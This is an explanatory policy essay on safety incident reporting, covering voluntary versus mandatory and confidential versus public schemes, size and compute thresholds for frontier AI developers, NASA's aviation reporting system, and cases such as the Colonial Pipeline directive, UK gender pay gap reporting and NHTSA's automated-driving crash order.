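# From voluntary to mandatory safety reporting, and the size thresholds that decide who must report

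## Voluntary, mandatory, confidential and public reporting: the basic distinctions

Safety incident reporting is the practice of telling an outside body, usually a government agency, about an event that caused harm or could have. Airlines, hospitals, nuclear plants, drug makers and railways all do it, each under its own rules. The agency generally wants the reports for one of two purposes, which Wei and Heim (2025) call learning and accountability. Their paper, *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, compares nine American industries to find lessons for AI. Learning means using past events to prevent new ones, and accountability means making whoever caused the harm correct it or pay for it. Wei and Heim find that few systems manage both, since a person who expects a fine for reporting has a good reason to stay silent.

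Regulators who want to learn from reports tend to make reporting voluntary and confidential, while those who want to hold firms to account tend to make it mandatory. But a regulator can combine these features differently, for example by requiring reports and keeping them confidential.

### Three separate questions

Whether an organisation must report, who sees the report, and whether anyone can use it against the reporter are separate questions. People often conflate them, assuming that voluntary reports are private and safe for the reporter, while mandatory reports are public and can lead to punishment.

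In a voluntary scheme, no law obliges an organisation to join or to report anything. A mandatory regime legally requires organisations to report and penalises those that don't. A hybrid regime requires them to report serious events and keeps a voluntary channel for other events.

Confidentiality concerns the reporter's identity more than the contents of the report. Wei and Heim distinguish three kinds of reporting by who knows the reporter's identity: everyone who receives the information (open), only some trusted people (confidential), or only the reporter (anonymous). An agency can therefore publish the substance of a confidential report if it removes whatever would identify the sender. NASA does this with reports from pilots and other aviation staff. Concealing a company's identity is harder than concealing a pilot's. If only a handful of firms could have had a particular accident, a description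 of it may be enough to identify the firm.

A safe harbour is a rule that limits the legal consequences of what an organisation reports in good faith. Confidentiality alone does not provide this protection, because a regulator can keep a report confidential and still issue a fine based on it. Reporting to a body that cannot punish the organisation is not enough either. The US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates air accidents, has no regulatory authority and so cannot punish an airline, but that alone does not stop another agency or a claimant's lawyer from using the same facts.

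Even careful writers blend these questions. Wei and Heim define a voluntary system as one whose participants generally face no formal consequences after reporting or after failing to report. The words about failing to report concern compulsion. The words about reporting concern legal protection, and a regulator could grant one without the other. With two possible answers to each question there are eight combinations, and all eight make sense:

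| Duty to report? | Public, with the reporter's name? | Usable against the reporter? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | No | A pilot tells NASA about a near collision. NASA removes the name, and the aviation regulator, with certain exceptions, cannot use the report to punish. |
| No | No | Yes | A food company privately warns its inspector about a faulty freezer, and the inspector remains free to fine it. |
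| No | Yes | No | A hospital publishes an account of a medication error under a law that keeps such accounts out of court. |
| No | Yes | Yes | A software firm posts a history of its own outage, and a customer's lawyer quotes it. |
| Yes | No | No | A railway must tell an investigator about every train that passes a red signal. The investigator keeps the name secret, and the law bars prosecution. |
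| Yes | No | Yes | A bank must tell its supervisor about a payments failure. The public never hears of it, but the supervisor can fine the bank. |
| Yes | Yes | No | A mine must publish a notice of every roof collapse, and courts may not treat the notice as an admission of fault. |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | A maker of medical devices must report malfunctions to the US Food and Drug Administration, which discloses reports and can act against the maker. |

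The pilot and the device maker are real cases from Wei and Heim. The other six are hypothetical and show only that the combination is coherent, not that it is common. Wei and Heim find that mandatory systems for companies are mostly open or confidential. Anonymity suits these systems poorly because investigators cannot easily follow up an anonymous report.

AI already has voluntary public reporting. The AI Incident Database, a private project, accepts submissions from anyone, filters them and publishes the result. Most of its leading contributors come from civil society, so reports rarely come from the people whose system failed. These contributors have less to fear from publication than a developer would, but they know less about what went wrong.

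Proposals for AI reporting often leave the three questions open. Of the 30 articles Wei and Heim reviewed, 21 did not discuss the reporter's anonymity, 18 did not say whether reporting would be compulsory, and 14 did not say what would happen after a report arrived. A proposal that omits all three could fit any row of the table.

### Incidents, near misses and hazards

Wei and Heim define four terms, ordered by how close each comes to actual harm. Suppose an AI model can produce convincing fake videos of politicians. That capability is a hazard, a condition that makes harm possible. Once the developer releases the model to the public, the hazard is in an environment where it can cause harm, which Wei and Heim call a hazardous situation. If a user makes a fake video and social media platforms remove it before it spreads, that is a near miss, an event that could have caused harm but did not.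 If the video spreads and deceives voters, it is a harm event. Wei and Heim count only near misses and harm events as incidents. In a hazard or hazardous situation, nothing has happened yet, so someone has to look for it, for instance by testing the model.

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries, defines incidents differently. It defines an AI incident as an event that leads to harm, such as injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of human rights or damage to property. An AI hazard is an event that could plausibly lead to such harm. *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) presents these definitions as the basis for both voluntary and mandatory reporting. *Name it to tame it*, the OECD's plain-language guide to the definitions, describes the difference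 as one between actual and potential harm. The fake video that the platforms caught in time is thus an incident for Wei and Heim but a hazard for the OECD. In aviation, the worst events are called "accidents", and "incident" refers only to less serious events.

Whether "incident" includes near misses matters because near misses are common. Wei and Heim cite an estimate that they are up to 300 times as frequent as harm events, and a hospital study in which 82% of reported safety incidents harmed nobody. Both figures come from medicine, and the ratio for AI may be quite different. Still, a law that requires firms to report "incidents" could produce very few reports or very many, depending on which definition its drafters used. The broad sense (an event that caused harm or could have) works better for comparing industries, because it leaves the decision about what firms must report to a separate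 rule.

### Incident reports, periodic disclosures and safety documents

An incident report is due only after an incident, while a periodic disclosure is due on a fixed schedule. For example, a factory may have to report its emissions every year, or an employer its pay figures, whether the year went well or badly. Periodic disclosure is easier to enforce because the regulator knows when a return is due and can easily spot a missing one. When no incident report arrives, the regulator can't tell from that alone whether there was no incident or someone failed to report it.

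A legal duty to report does not guarantee reports. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, a study the state's governor requested, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) point to evidence of low compliance even where reporting is mandatory, as with adverse reactions to vaccines. They suggest that reporting works best where the reporter shares the regulator's interest in the risk, or where the duty comes with a safe harbour or another incentive.

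In a public document about safety, a company describes how it tests its products and manages their risks, usually before anything has gone wrong. AI developers publish a fair number of these, including safety policies and test results for particular models. The word "reporting" can mislead because it sometimes refers to this kind of disclosure rather than to accident reports. According to the OECD, the G7's Hiroshima process on AI produced a "reporting framework" for developers of advanced systems in February 2025. The framework is voluntary, and the OECD says it is meant to make developers' risk measures transparent and comparable, so a developer could complete it properly without mentioning any accidents.

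In practice, public documents do not replace incident reports either. Bommasani and colleagues cite an index that scored 14 major developers on openness in 2024. The average score was 47% for information about risks, 31% for information about measures against those risks, and 15% for information about the effects of models in use, where many incidents would show up.

Companies also share safety information with one another. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) distinguishes this sharing, which is continuous and runs in several directions, from incident reporting, which follows a defined event and goes one way, typically from company to authority. The forum is an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI. In March 2025, its members signed a voluntary agreement to share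 information about weaknesses, threats and dangerous capabilities with one another. The agreement does not require them to report anything to governments.

### Who must report, and what

Whether a report is required depends on a size threshold and an event threshold. Organisations must report if their size or activity, measured by staff, revenue, emissions or users, for example, is above the size threshold. The event threshold then determines which events they must report, based on the kind or severity of the event.

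Suppose a law requires chemical companies with at least 250 staff to report any leak that puts someone in hospital. Larkfield Solvents, an invented company, has 40 staff when a valve fails and the leak puts three workers in hospital. The leak meets the event threshold, but Larkfield is below the size threshold, so it doesn't have to report. Some years later, when the company has 300 staff, the same kind of valve fails while the yard is empty. Larkfield now meets the size threshold, but nobody is hurt, so again it doesn't have to report. The regulator misses both the injuries and the later near miss, even though they came from the same fault.

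Lawmakers who want reports from Larkfield can lower the staff threshold or widen the list of reportable events. Lowering the threshold brings in new companies, many of which have no one whose job is to deal with regulators, while widening the list brings more reports from companies already covered. The Frontier Model Forum argues against defining reportable AI events too broadly, because many minor reports could make the serious ones harder to spot. It also argues that near misses often belong in voluntary channels. The argument is reasonable, though the forum's members are among the firms that would have to report.

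The two tests also differ in when a company learns whether it meets them. In January, Larkfield can count its staff and train people for a duty that might arise in June, but it cannot know whether a valve will fail. Bommasani and colleagues make the related point that some quantities used in size thresholds can be measured early and others only late, and that a firm can prepare if it knows in advance that a rule covers it. Head count is available at any time, but the number of people who use a product is known only after launch.

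### Frontier models and training compute

A foundation model is an AI model that can serve many different purposes and is expensive to build because it requires large amounts of data and computing power. Frontier models are the most capable foundation models at a given time, so any list of them goes out of date quickly. In March 2025, Bommasani and colleagues listed Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek's R1 among their examples. A law cannot simply require "the most capable" developers to report, because a developer needs to know whether the law applies to it.

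Lawmakers have mostly decided who must report by setting a threshold for training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which count total work rather than speed. The European Union's AI Act uses 10^25 operations as its default threshold for models that pose systemic risk, and California's SB 53, a state law on frontier AI, uses 10^26. A machine that performs a billion billion operations per second would take just under four months to reach the European threshold and a little over three years to reach the Californian one, though in practice developers spread the work over many thousands of chips.

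One advantage of compute as a size threshold is that a developer can estimate it before training starts. But compute measures what went into a model, not what the model can do or how many people rely on it, and a developer with a small staff and little revenue can exceed the threshold. The choice of measure therefore decides which companies a law covers, much as the 250-staff figure did for Larkfield.

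Regulators in many fields first invited safety reports and later required them, usually only above a certain size. For both chemical plants and AI developers, the hard part is deciding when a voluntary scheme should become mandatory, and for whom.

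## What voluntary confidential reporting delivers and where it falls short

The case for mandatory reporting depends partly on how well voluntary schemes work, because a regulator has little reason to compel reports that people already send freely. One of the oldest and largest voluntary schemes is the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), which NASA has run in the United States since 1976 in place of a scheme that pilots did not trust.

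### Why pilots would not report to their regulator

On 1 December 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountaintop in Virginia while approaching Dulles Airport, and everyone aboard died. The crew had misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control and descended to 1,800 feet too early. Investigators learned that another airline's crew had made the same mistake in the same place six weeks earlier and narrowly missed the mountain. According to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026), that airline warned its own pilots, but no system existed for warning pilots outside the company. AOPA, an association of aircraft owners and pilots, adds that the airline, United, told the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American aviation regulator, and that the FAA didn't know what to do with the information.

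The FAA responded with a voluntary programme for incidents after 30 April 1975. In the circular announcing it, *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (1975), the agency asked pilots, controllers and others to send reports directly to one of its own offices in Washington. It had learned from an earlier programme on near collisions that willingness to report depended largely on anonymity, and it acknowledged that fear of punishment kept many incidents hidden. So it offered to waive disciplinary action against everyone involved in a violation if one of them reported it within five days. The offer excluded accidents, crimes, reckless operation, gross negligence and wilful misconduct. The agency granted anonymity only on written request and as far as the law allowed. The form had a box for requesting it beside the space for the reporter's name and signature.

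AOPA says the programme received no reports in its first six months. William Reynard, who later directed ASRS, gives no figure in *The Acquisition and Use of Incident Data* and mentions only "misgivings" about an enforcement agency collecting such sensitive information. The pilots' union told the FAA bluntly that the agency could not be the one to receive the reports.

The FAA then asked NASA to take over. NASA could not punish anyone, and its researchers wanted data on human error. The new system opened on 15 April 1976 and received 1,464 reports in its first quarter, according to *NASA aviation safety reporting system*, an early account of its results. The FAA offered a waiver of discipline both before and after the change, so sending reports to NASA instead probably mattered more than leniency did. But NASA also promised stronger confidentiality and involved the unions in designing the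 system, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the new recipient.

### How a report loses its name

Each report form has a strip with the reporter's name and contact details. NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* describes what happens after a report arrives. Two analysts read it within five working days. If it describes a hazard that needs fixing, they can send an alert, without names, to whoever can fix it. An analyst may telephone the reporter to clear up a detail, so NASA can't remove the name on the first day. NASA then stamps the strip with the date, returns it to the reporter and keeps no copy. Staff also delete the names of other people, companies and aircraft. They merge reports about the same event into one record, add the records selected for detailed analysis to a public database, and destroy the original reports.

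A report to NASA starts out confidential and becomes anonymous, because NASA no longer knows who sent it. The FAA's current circular, *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), states that confidentiality has never been breached under NASA's management. Although the FAA funds the system, NASA bars the system's analysts and managers from also working for the FAA or an airline.

### What protection a reporter gets

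The FAA makes reporters two promises. It will not use a report, or anything derived from one, in enforcement action, and a federal regulation has backed that promise since 1979. It will also waive the penalty for a violation that it discovers in some other way, if the person meets four conditions:

- The violation was inadvertent.
- It involved no crime, no accident and no sign that the person is unqualified or incompetent.
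- The FAA has not found the person in violation of its rules in the previous five years.
- The person sent NASA a report within ten days of the violation, or of the date when they knew or should have known about it.

Suppose a pilot climbs above an assigned altitude by mistake and reports it to NASA that week. A controller also noticed, and the FAA opens a case based on the controller's evidence. The FAA can still find that the pilot broke the rule, but the pilot can avoid a fine or a suspended licence by showing the strip that NASA returned as proof of the report. Until the pilot shows it, the FAA doesn't know who filed the report.

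A pilot who broke a rule on purpose would lose the waiver of penalties, but NASA would still remove their name from the report, and the FAA still couldn't use it against them.

The original waiver was more generous, and the FAA narrowed it in 1979 after a dispute over whether reporters needed one at all. Reynard thinks that keeping the broad version would eventually have ended both the waiver and the reporting system. In his view, a scheme could start without any waiver of penalties, but the ban on using reports is essential. The growth in reporting fits this view, rising from about 400 reports a month in the system's early days to 8,841 a month by 2023, under the stricter terms.

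Accidents and crimes fall outside both promises. NASA forwards accident reports, with the reporter's name still on them, to the National Transportation Safety Board and the FAA. It sends reports of crimes to the Department of Justice and the FAA. A report to NASA also doesn't replace any report that the law already requires. So the best-known voluntary scheme in safety regulation has always been a way to learn about less serious events, while a separate legal duty covers the reporting of accidents.

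### What the reports are good for

NASA has received over 2.3 million reports since 1976, and now generally receives more than 10,000 a month. In February 2026 it received only 8,846, and airline and air-taxi pilots sent 53% of them.

The reports are most useful for finding particular hazards. NASA has issued more than 8,150 alerts. After one in 2023, Los Angeles airport agreed to enlarge and move a painted X on pavement that crews might mistake for part of the active airfield. After another, the FAA began correcting two charts that showed different directions for the same holding pattern. NASA cannot order such changes, so they depend on the alert's recipient acting on it.

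Reports also explain why people made mistakes, which wreckage rarely does. Reynard found human error in more than 70% of them, often with a frank account of what the reporter had been thinking. He argues that compulsory reports are more numerous but more superficial, because people just complete the form and worry about how the authorities will use their answers. That is plausible, but he doesn't compare the two, and Denmark and the EU have since combined compulsory aviation reporting with protection for reporters. He thinks it reasonable to say that ASRS has saved lives, but concedes that prevented accidents can't be documented.

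### Why the counts are not incident rates

The number of reports equals the number of incidents multiplied by the share that people report. NASA knows only the number of reports. Suppose pilots have 1,000 near misses one year and report 10% of them, or 100. The next year they have 800 and report 15%, or 120. Reports have risen by a fifth even though flying has become safer.

The actual figures are just as hard to interpret. Reports fell 39%, from 107,879 in 2019 to 65,656 in 2020, as the pandemic cut air traffic. Dividing by the number of flights would correct for that, but not for changes in people's willingness to report. AVweb's *NASA Says ASRS Record Numbers Reflect ‘Healthy Safety Culture’* reports that when intake recovered to 106,087 in 2023, NASA called the rise a "positive indication of a healthy safety culture". It may well have been, but the count alone is not evidence of a healthier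 culture or of safer flying, because more reports can mean the first and fewer can mean the second.

The FAA advises against using ASRS data to measure trends or distributions. Some people have never heard of the system, some groups are keener to report than others, and people may not report events that seem minor. NASA does not check the reports, and even senior pilots often misjudge how far their aircraft dropped in turbulence. The waiver probably skews the sample as well, because it gives legal protection to pilots who report after breaking a rule but no incentive to those who met an equally dangerous hazard without breaking one.

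The Air Charter Safety Foundation (ACSF), which collects voluntary reports from charter operators, ran into the same difficulty. Its *ASAP Mid Year Safety Review* (2025) showed a fall from 210 reports in January to 146 in June. The review suggested quieter weather, better training and safer flying as explanations, but acknowledged that people might be reporting less. ACSF's *ASAP Mid Year Safety Review* (2026) described such data as good for showing where risk is concentrated but not yet good enough to measure how much it has changed. The foundation made an exception for its two largest categories, arguing that hundreds of reports a year make their trends meaningful. That is a mistake if the trends are meant to measure risk, because a large sample reduces random noise but doesn't correct for changes in pilots' willingness to report.

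One remedy is to ask a sample of pilots what happened to them, rather than wait for volunteers. NASA tried this in a separate project, the National Aviation Operations Monitoring Service. But *Safety survey yields unreliable data* (Wood, 2009) reported that a review concluded nobody should use that survey's data for rates or trends either. Comparing several sources has worked better. Wei and Heim cite a study that estimated that 91% of wildlife collisions with commercial aircraft reached the FAA's reporting systems. At least ten systems besides the main one contributed reports, so the FAA did not depend on one group's willingness to come forward.

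*An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (Dixon and Frase, 2024) found that voluntary reporting in health care missed incidents and also produced data that analysts could not compare. A regulator can still use such reports to find a confusing chart, but cannot use them to tell whether an industry is getting safer or which firms are the most dangerous.

### The argument that firms will disclose anyway

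Some economic theory suggests that firms will reveal their safety records without a legal duty. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom, in separate 1981 papers, showed that under certain conditions a seller will disclose the quality of its goods because buyers treat silence as a bad sign. If those conditions hold, mandatory disclosure is unnecessary as long as the law punishes lying.

In an invented example, the cargo airline Alder has 2 serious incidents a year, and its three competitors, Birch, Cedar and Dogwood, have 9, 11 and 12. Customers know the four figures but not which airline has which. They pay an airline $1 million less for each incident a year they expect it to have. At first no airline publishes its record, so customers expect the average, 8.5, from each. Alder can earn more by publishing its record. Once it does, customers know that the other three have the higher figures, and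 they raise their estimate for each.

| Airlines still silent | Incidents customers assume | Who gains by disclosing |
|---|---|---|
| Alder, Birch, Cedar, Dogwood | 8.5 | Alder, by $6.5 million |
| Birch, Cedar, Dogwood | 10.7 | Birch, by $1.7 million |
| Cedar, Dogwood | 11.5 | Cedar, by $0.5 million |
| Dogwood | 12 | Nobody |

Economists call this process unravelling. Dogwood never publishes anything, but customers can still work out its record from its silence. The argument holds when everyone knows that a firm has a figure, the firm can publish it cheaply, and outsiders can check it. Safety incidents rarely meet all three conditions.

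Ronald Dye pointed out in 1985 that silence looks less suspicious when customers think a firm may have no information to disclose. Suppose each of the four airlines has a twin with the same true record that never kept count. The twins have nothing to publish and cannot prove it. Alder and Birch still disclose, leaving six silent airlines (Cedar, Dogwood and the four twins) with an average of 9.5 incidents. Cedar has 11, so it now does better by staying silent, and so does Dogwood.

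The problem is worse for a single incident than for an annual total. In an ordinary week most airlines have no near miss to report, so customers cannot sensibly punish every airline that says nothing. Before Flight 514 crashed, passengers had no reason to find United's silence suspicious. Silence after a crash would be suspicious because everyone knows the crash has happened, but for the same reason the public hardly needs the airline to disclose it.

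**Disclosure costs money.** Robert Verrecchia showed in 1983 that even a fixed cost of disclosure can stop the unravelling. If publishing a record costs each airline $1 million, Cedar will not pay it to gain half a million. If it costs $2 million, Birch stays silent too, and only the safest airline discloses. With incidents, the cost is probably highest for the firms with the most to admit, which are the ones a regulator most wants to hear from, because each admission may bring a lawsuit or a fine. Reynard describes the potential consequences of admitting an error after an accident as "staggering".

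**Customers may be unable to check the claim.** A buyer can test how much a lorry carries, but an airline that reports only two incidents cannot easily prove that there were no others. Dogwood could falsely claim two as well. Customers who cannot tell which claim is true will ignore both and go back to assuming that each airline is average. An auditor could help by inspecting internal records, but that gives a careless firm a reason to keep poor records.

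This mechanism doesn't work when reports are confidential. NASA deletes company names from ASRS reports, so an airline gains no reputation for candour when its staff report, and nobody can hold their silence against it when they don't. At most, the theory supports leaving public disclosure to the market, and it gives no reason to expect firms to send confidential reports.

### The free-rider problem

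Firms may also keep incidents from one another, even when neither customers nor regulators would find out. Suppose four airlines share a confidential reporting pool. Reporting an incident costs an airline $3 million in staff time and legal risk, and saves each of the other three $2 million. If every airline reports one incident, each spends $3 million, saves $6 million and ends up $3 million ahead. But an airline that reads the others' reports and sends none of its own ends up $6 million ahead. Whatever the others do, each airline does better by not reporting, and if all of them reason this way, none will report.

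ASRS partly avoids this problem because it relies on individuals. Pilots who report may have a penalty waived, a benefit they would not get by only reading other people's reports. A firm needs its own incentive, and NLR's *Proliferation of voluntarily-submitted safety information* notes that the FAA's other voluntary programmes offer incentives to airlines as well as to their employees.

Many American airlines also run internal schemes in which pilots report to their own company and receive limited protection from the FAA. In *ASRS*, a paper from about 2002 that argues for independent confidential reporting, NASA warned that a company might suppress such reports if they put it at a competitive disadvantage. If the company doesn't pass them on, other airlines never learn from them, as happened before the TWA crash. NASA runs the national alternative, so it had an interest in giving this warning,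 but it also noted that most of the company schemes supported sharing their data with it. Members of the Frontier Model Forum have agreed to share information on AI risks, but they have to overcome the same temptation to share less than they receive.

### Peer reporting in nuclear power

American nuclear utilities set up their own scheme for sharing safety information after an accident with a history much like Flight 514's. In 1977, a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and operators misread the situation and reduced the emergency cooling. They recovered in time. The lesson did not reach the operators at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, who made a similar mistake in March 1979, and part of the reactor core melted.

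Later that year the industry founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). It collects and analyses accounts of events at member plants and circulates the lessons. It also sends teams that include staff from other operators to inspect each plant, and gives the plant an unpublished rating. *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance* (Simpson, Ortega and Trager, 2025) judges that industry consortia have been key to better safety in both aviation and nuclear power. It is hard to say how much of the improvement INPO caused, because the federal regulator also tightened its rules after the same accident.

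Joseph Rees's 1994 book *Hostages of Each Other* gives the fullest account of why nuclear operators took part. The title refers to their belief that another serious accident at any plant could finish the whole industry. That belief gave each operator a stake in the others' safety, but an operator could still be careless and hope that the rest would be careful. INPO discouraged this by disclosing its plant ratings when the chief executives met, so the head of a badly run plant had to face his peers. The industry's mutual insurer also considered the ratings when it set premiums.

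Two features of the industry helped. Most American nuclear operators at the time were regional monopolies, so a utility could admit a fault to the others without losing customers to them. AI developers, by contrast, compete for the same customers. The law also already required nuclear operators to report significant events to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, so INPO's sharing supplemented a mandatory regime.

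The regulator's power mattered most when peer pressure failed. INPO criticised the management of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years, with little effect. In 1987 the commission ordered the plant to shut down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then took its criticism to the owner's board of directors, and the company's top executives left.

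## What turns a voluntary scheme into a legal duty

Peach Bottom's owner acted on its peers' criticism only after the federal regulator had shut the plant. In most industries no regulator holds such a power in reserve when a voluntary scheme begins, and someone has to create the legal duty later. Four things commonly prompt this escalation:

- A shock, meaning an accident or attack so serious that the government has to respond in public.
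- Measured non-participation, where someone counts how many organisations took part and the number is embarrassingly low.
- Pressure from firms that already report. They bear a cost that their rivals avoid, and they want the law to bind the rivals too.
- A deadline or review clause, written in advance, that commits the government to act or reconsider by a certain date.

Three American cases and one British case show how these triggers work. In all four, the government made reporting mandatory, so they can show how a voluntary scheme becomes a legal duty but not how often one stays voluntary.

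### Pipelines

In 2007 Congress authorised the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) to regulate pipeline security. The agency chose to publish voluntary guidelines instead, despite several calls for binding standards, according to Hunton Andrews Kurth's *Department of Homeland Security Unveils New Cybersecurity Measures for Critical Pipelines*. Voluntary guidelines on reporting cyberattacks had been in place since 2010, according to a legal note on JD Supra. The National Security Archive's *Cyber Brief After Colonial Pipeline DHS Less Advice More Rules* (2021) quotes the TSA's statement that its guidance "does not impose requirements on any person or company". It is unclear how many operators followed it.

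On 8 May 2021 the Colonial Pipeline Company announced that it had shut its main fuel line after a ransomware attack, in which criminals lock a victim's computer files and demand payment. The line normally delivered more than 100 million gallons of fuel a day. It stayed closed for nearly a week, causing panic-buying and regional shortages, according to S&P Global's *Pipeline operators must start reporting cyberattacks to government* (2021).

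The TSA issued a binding directive on 27 May, effective the next day. Operators now had 12 hours to report any confirmed or potential cyber incident to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), a sister agency. OK Energy Today's *Homeland Security to require cybersecurity reporting by pipeline industry* (2021) adds that they had to appoint a coordinator who could be reached at any hour, and to review their defences within 30 days. The directive covered only operators that the TSA had notified of their critical status, and another note on JD Supra puts their number at 100. It did not explicitly mention fines, but officials said violations could lead to them, according to Morrison Foerster's *TSA Requires Pipeline Operators to Meet Cybersecurity Requirements, Threatens Fines*.

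On 19 July the TSA issued a second directive, which required operators to implement specified protections against cyberattack (Department of Homeland Security, *Ratification of Security Directive*, 2021). In about ten weeks, operators had gone from voluntary guidelines to compulsory reporting and then to compulsory security measures.

### Cyber incidents in other industries

A 2015 federal law encouraged companies in every industry to share technical signs of cyberattacks with the government and one another. Sharing was voluntary, and the law protected companies that did it from some lawsuits. It is unclear how many companies took part. Dixon and Frase describe a subsequent shift in American cybersecurity from standards and other "soft laws" towards mandatory reporting in selected areas.

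The broadest of these mandates is the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA), which became law on 15 March 2022. The Colonial attack ten months earlier was probably one reason for it. CIRCIA requires organisations in fields such as energy and health care to report substantial cyber incidents to CISA within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24. It also gives legal protection to those that report. CISA's proposed rule uses size as one test of who must report.

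None of these duties applies until CISA issues a final rule. Congress gave the agency two years to propose one and another 18 months to finish it. CISA published its proposal in 2024 but missed the deadline for the final rule, which was October 2025 according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *CISA Delays Cyber Incident Reporting Rules Until May 2026* (2025).

Companies had objected that the proposal covered too many of them, overlapped with other reporting rules and asked victims for sensitive information. They also warned that it would flood CISA with reports of minor incidents, according to Mondaq's *CISA Reopens Comment Opportunity on Cyber Incident Reporting Requirements* (2026). CISA scheduled public meetings for spring 2026 to hear more, but its parent department's funding lapsed and it held them in June instead. In July it expected to finish the rule in September, according to Nextgov's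 *CISA expects to finalize key cyber reporting rule by September* (2026). On 4 September, nearly four and a half years after the law passed, the rule was still not final and no company yet had to report under the law. *CISA Town Halls Signal Key Cyber Rule Changes Ahead* (Fein, Skeath and Leslie, 2026) suggested that the rule might at last be "taking shape".

### Gender pay gaps in the UK

In the British case, employers periodically disclose the difference between what they pay men and women, rather than reporting incidents. The case is useful here because there is a count of how many employers took part in the voluntary scheme.

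Section 78 of the *Equality Act 2010* let ministers require larger employers to publish their pay gaps. After a cabinet dispute over costs to business, described in Personnel Today's *Equality Bill*, the Labour government that proposed the power said it would not use it before 2013. Ministers wanted to give voluntary reporting until then to work, and to compel employers only if too few took part.

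Labour lost the 2010 election, and the coalition that replaced it left section 78 unused. In September 2011 the coalition launched Think, Act, Report, a scheme that encouraged employers to examine how they treated women and eventually to publish what they found. The UK government (2011) opened it to all employers but was particularly interested in those with at least 150 staff. The original review date of 2013 passed without regulations.

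By August 2014 more than 200 employers had signed up to the voluntary scheme, but only four of them, under 2%, had published anything about their pay gap, and two of those gave only general figures. Doyle Clayton's *Voluntary Gender Pay Gap Reporting Not Working* (2014) notes that the count emerged only because an opposition politician asked for it in Parliament. In surveys from before the scheme, published by the UK government as a baseline, between 1% and 4% of employers reported their pay gaps externally, depending on their size. Employers that had signed up were therefore apparently no more open than employers in general had been without the scheme. Ministers could have foreseen this, yet the UK government's *Think, Act, Report annual report* had presented the scheme as an example of "what can be achieved through voluntary arrangements".

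Before the 2015 election, the Liberal Democrats, the coalition's junior partner, promised compulsory gender pay gap reporting. Parliament passed an Act that year setting a deadline for ministers to make regulations. A lawyer quoted by Pinsent Masons was surprised at how little debate there had been. *The Equality Act 2010 (Gender Pay Gap Information) Regulations 2017* came into force on 6 April 2017 for private and voluntary-sector employers with 250 or more staff.

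In the first compulsory round of UK gender pay gap reporting, 10,503 companies reported, according to Fisher Phillips' *Insights from the UK's First Mandatory Gender Pay Gap Disclosures*. PwC's *Bridging the gap* counts 10,861 in the 2025/26 round. The regulations set no fine, so the prospect of punishment can't fully explain why companies report. Employers post their figures on a government website, where anyone can check whether a company has reported.

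The government is now following the same sequence with employers' action plans on gender equality. Osborne Clarke notes that these are voluntary in 2026 and that the government intends to make them compulsory from April 2027.

### Crashes involving automated driving

In 2020 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety in the United States, launched a scheme for companies to volunteer information about their road tests of automated vehicles. The scheme gave the agency little information about crashes. Before 2021 NHTSA's sources of prompt crash notices were limited and varied by manufacturer, according to Ballard Spahr (2023).

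In June 2021 NHTSA ordered manufacturers and operators to report crashes involving automated driving systems or driver-assistance systems that steer and brake while a human supervises. They had to report serious crashes within a day (FleetOwner, *NHTSA institutes ADAS crash reporting*, 2021). NHTSA didn't need a new law because it already had the power to demand information from vehicle makers, which its *First Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2021) cites as its authority.

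NHTSA has revised the order three times. The 2023 version included some changes that the industry had asked for, and the 2025 version went further. Companies now have five days instead of one to report a serious crash, as Mayer Brown (2025) explains, and they no longer have to report some crashes that cause less than $1,000 of damage. FleetOwner's *NHTSA loosens autonomous vehicle regulations* (2025) also lists an end to the requirement that every company involved report the same crash. That last change seems sensible, since NHTSA learned little from duplicate reports. But because of the longer deadline and the damage threshold, NHTSA learns of some crashes later and of others not at all.

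Sidley's *NHTSA Announces New Policies to Promote Autonomous Vehicles* concludes that the new administration kept the order's basic structure but eased its duties significantly, despite rumours that it would repeal the order. The order was due to expire in April 2026, and Mondaq's *NHTSA to Propose Rule Codifying Crash Reporting Requirements for Automated Driving* reported a plan to replace it with a permanent rule. In a 2026 filing, the Department of Transportation still treats the order as a current requirement.

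| | Voluntary request | Known participation | Legal instrument | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pipelines | Follow security guidelines and report cyberattacks | Unclear | Agency directive under an existing power | 11 years from the reporting guidelines; 20 days from the Colonial announcement |
| Cyber incidents | Share technical signs of attacks | Unclear | New statute, which needs a detailed rule | 6 years to the statute; rule unfinished more than 4 years later |
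| UK gender pay | Examine and publish pay data | 4 of more than 200 signatories had published by 2014 | Regulations under a power from 2010 | 5 years 7 months |
| Automated driving | Share information about road tests | Unclear; crash notices were patchy | Agency order under an existing power | About a year |

### How well the four triggers explain the cases

The shock of the Colonial Pipeline attack best explains the pipeline directive. The TSA had held its power for 14 years and had heard the arguments for using it. After the attack, critics faulted its voluntary approach (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2021), and it acted in under three weeks. A rule made after a shock can focus too narrowly on the last disaster, though this one at least covered operators other than Colonial.

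Low participation mattered in Britain, where only four of more than 200 signatories had published, which was hard to defend. But the figure had its effect through politics, as an election approached and one governing party wanted to distinguish itself from the other. Low participation may also be harder to use as a trigger for mandatory incident reporting, since a firm that reports no incidents may have had none. A government that wants to measure participation in an incident scheme therefore needs to count something else, such as how many firms have joined or have an internal reporting procedure.

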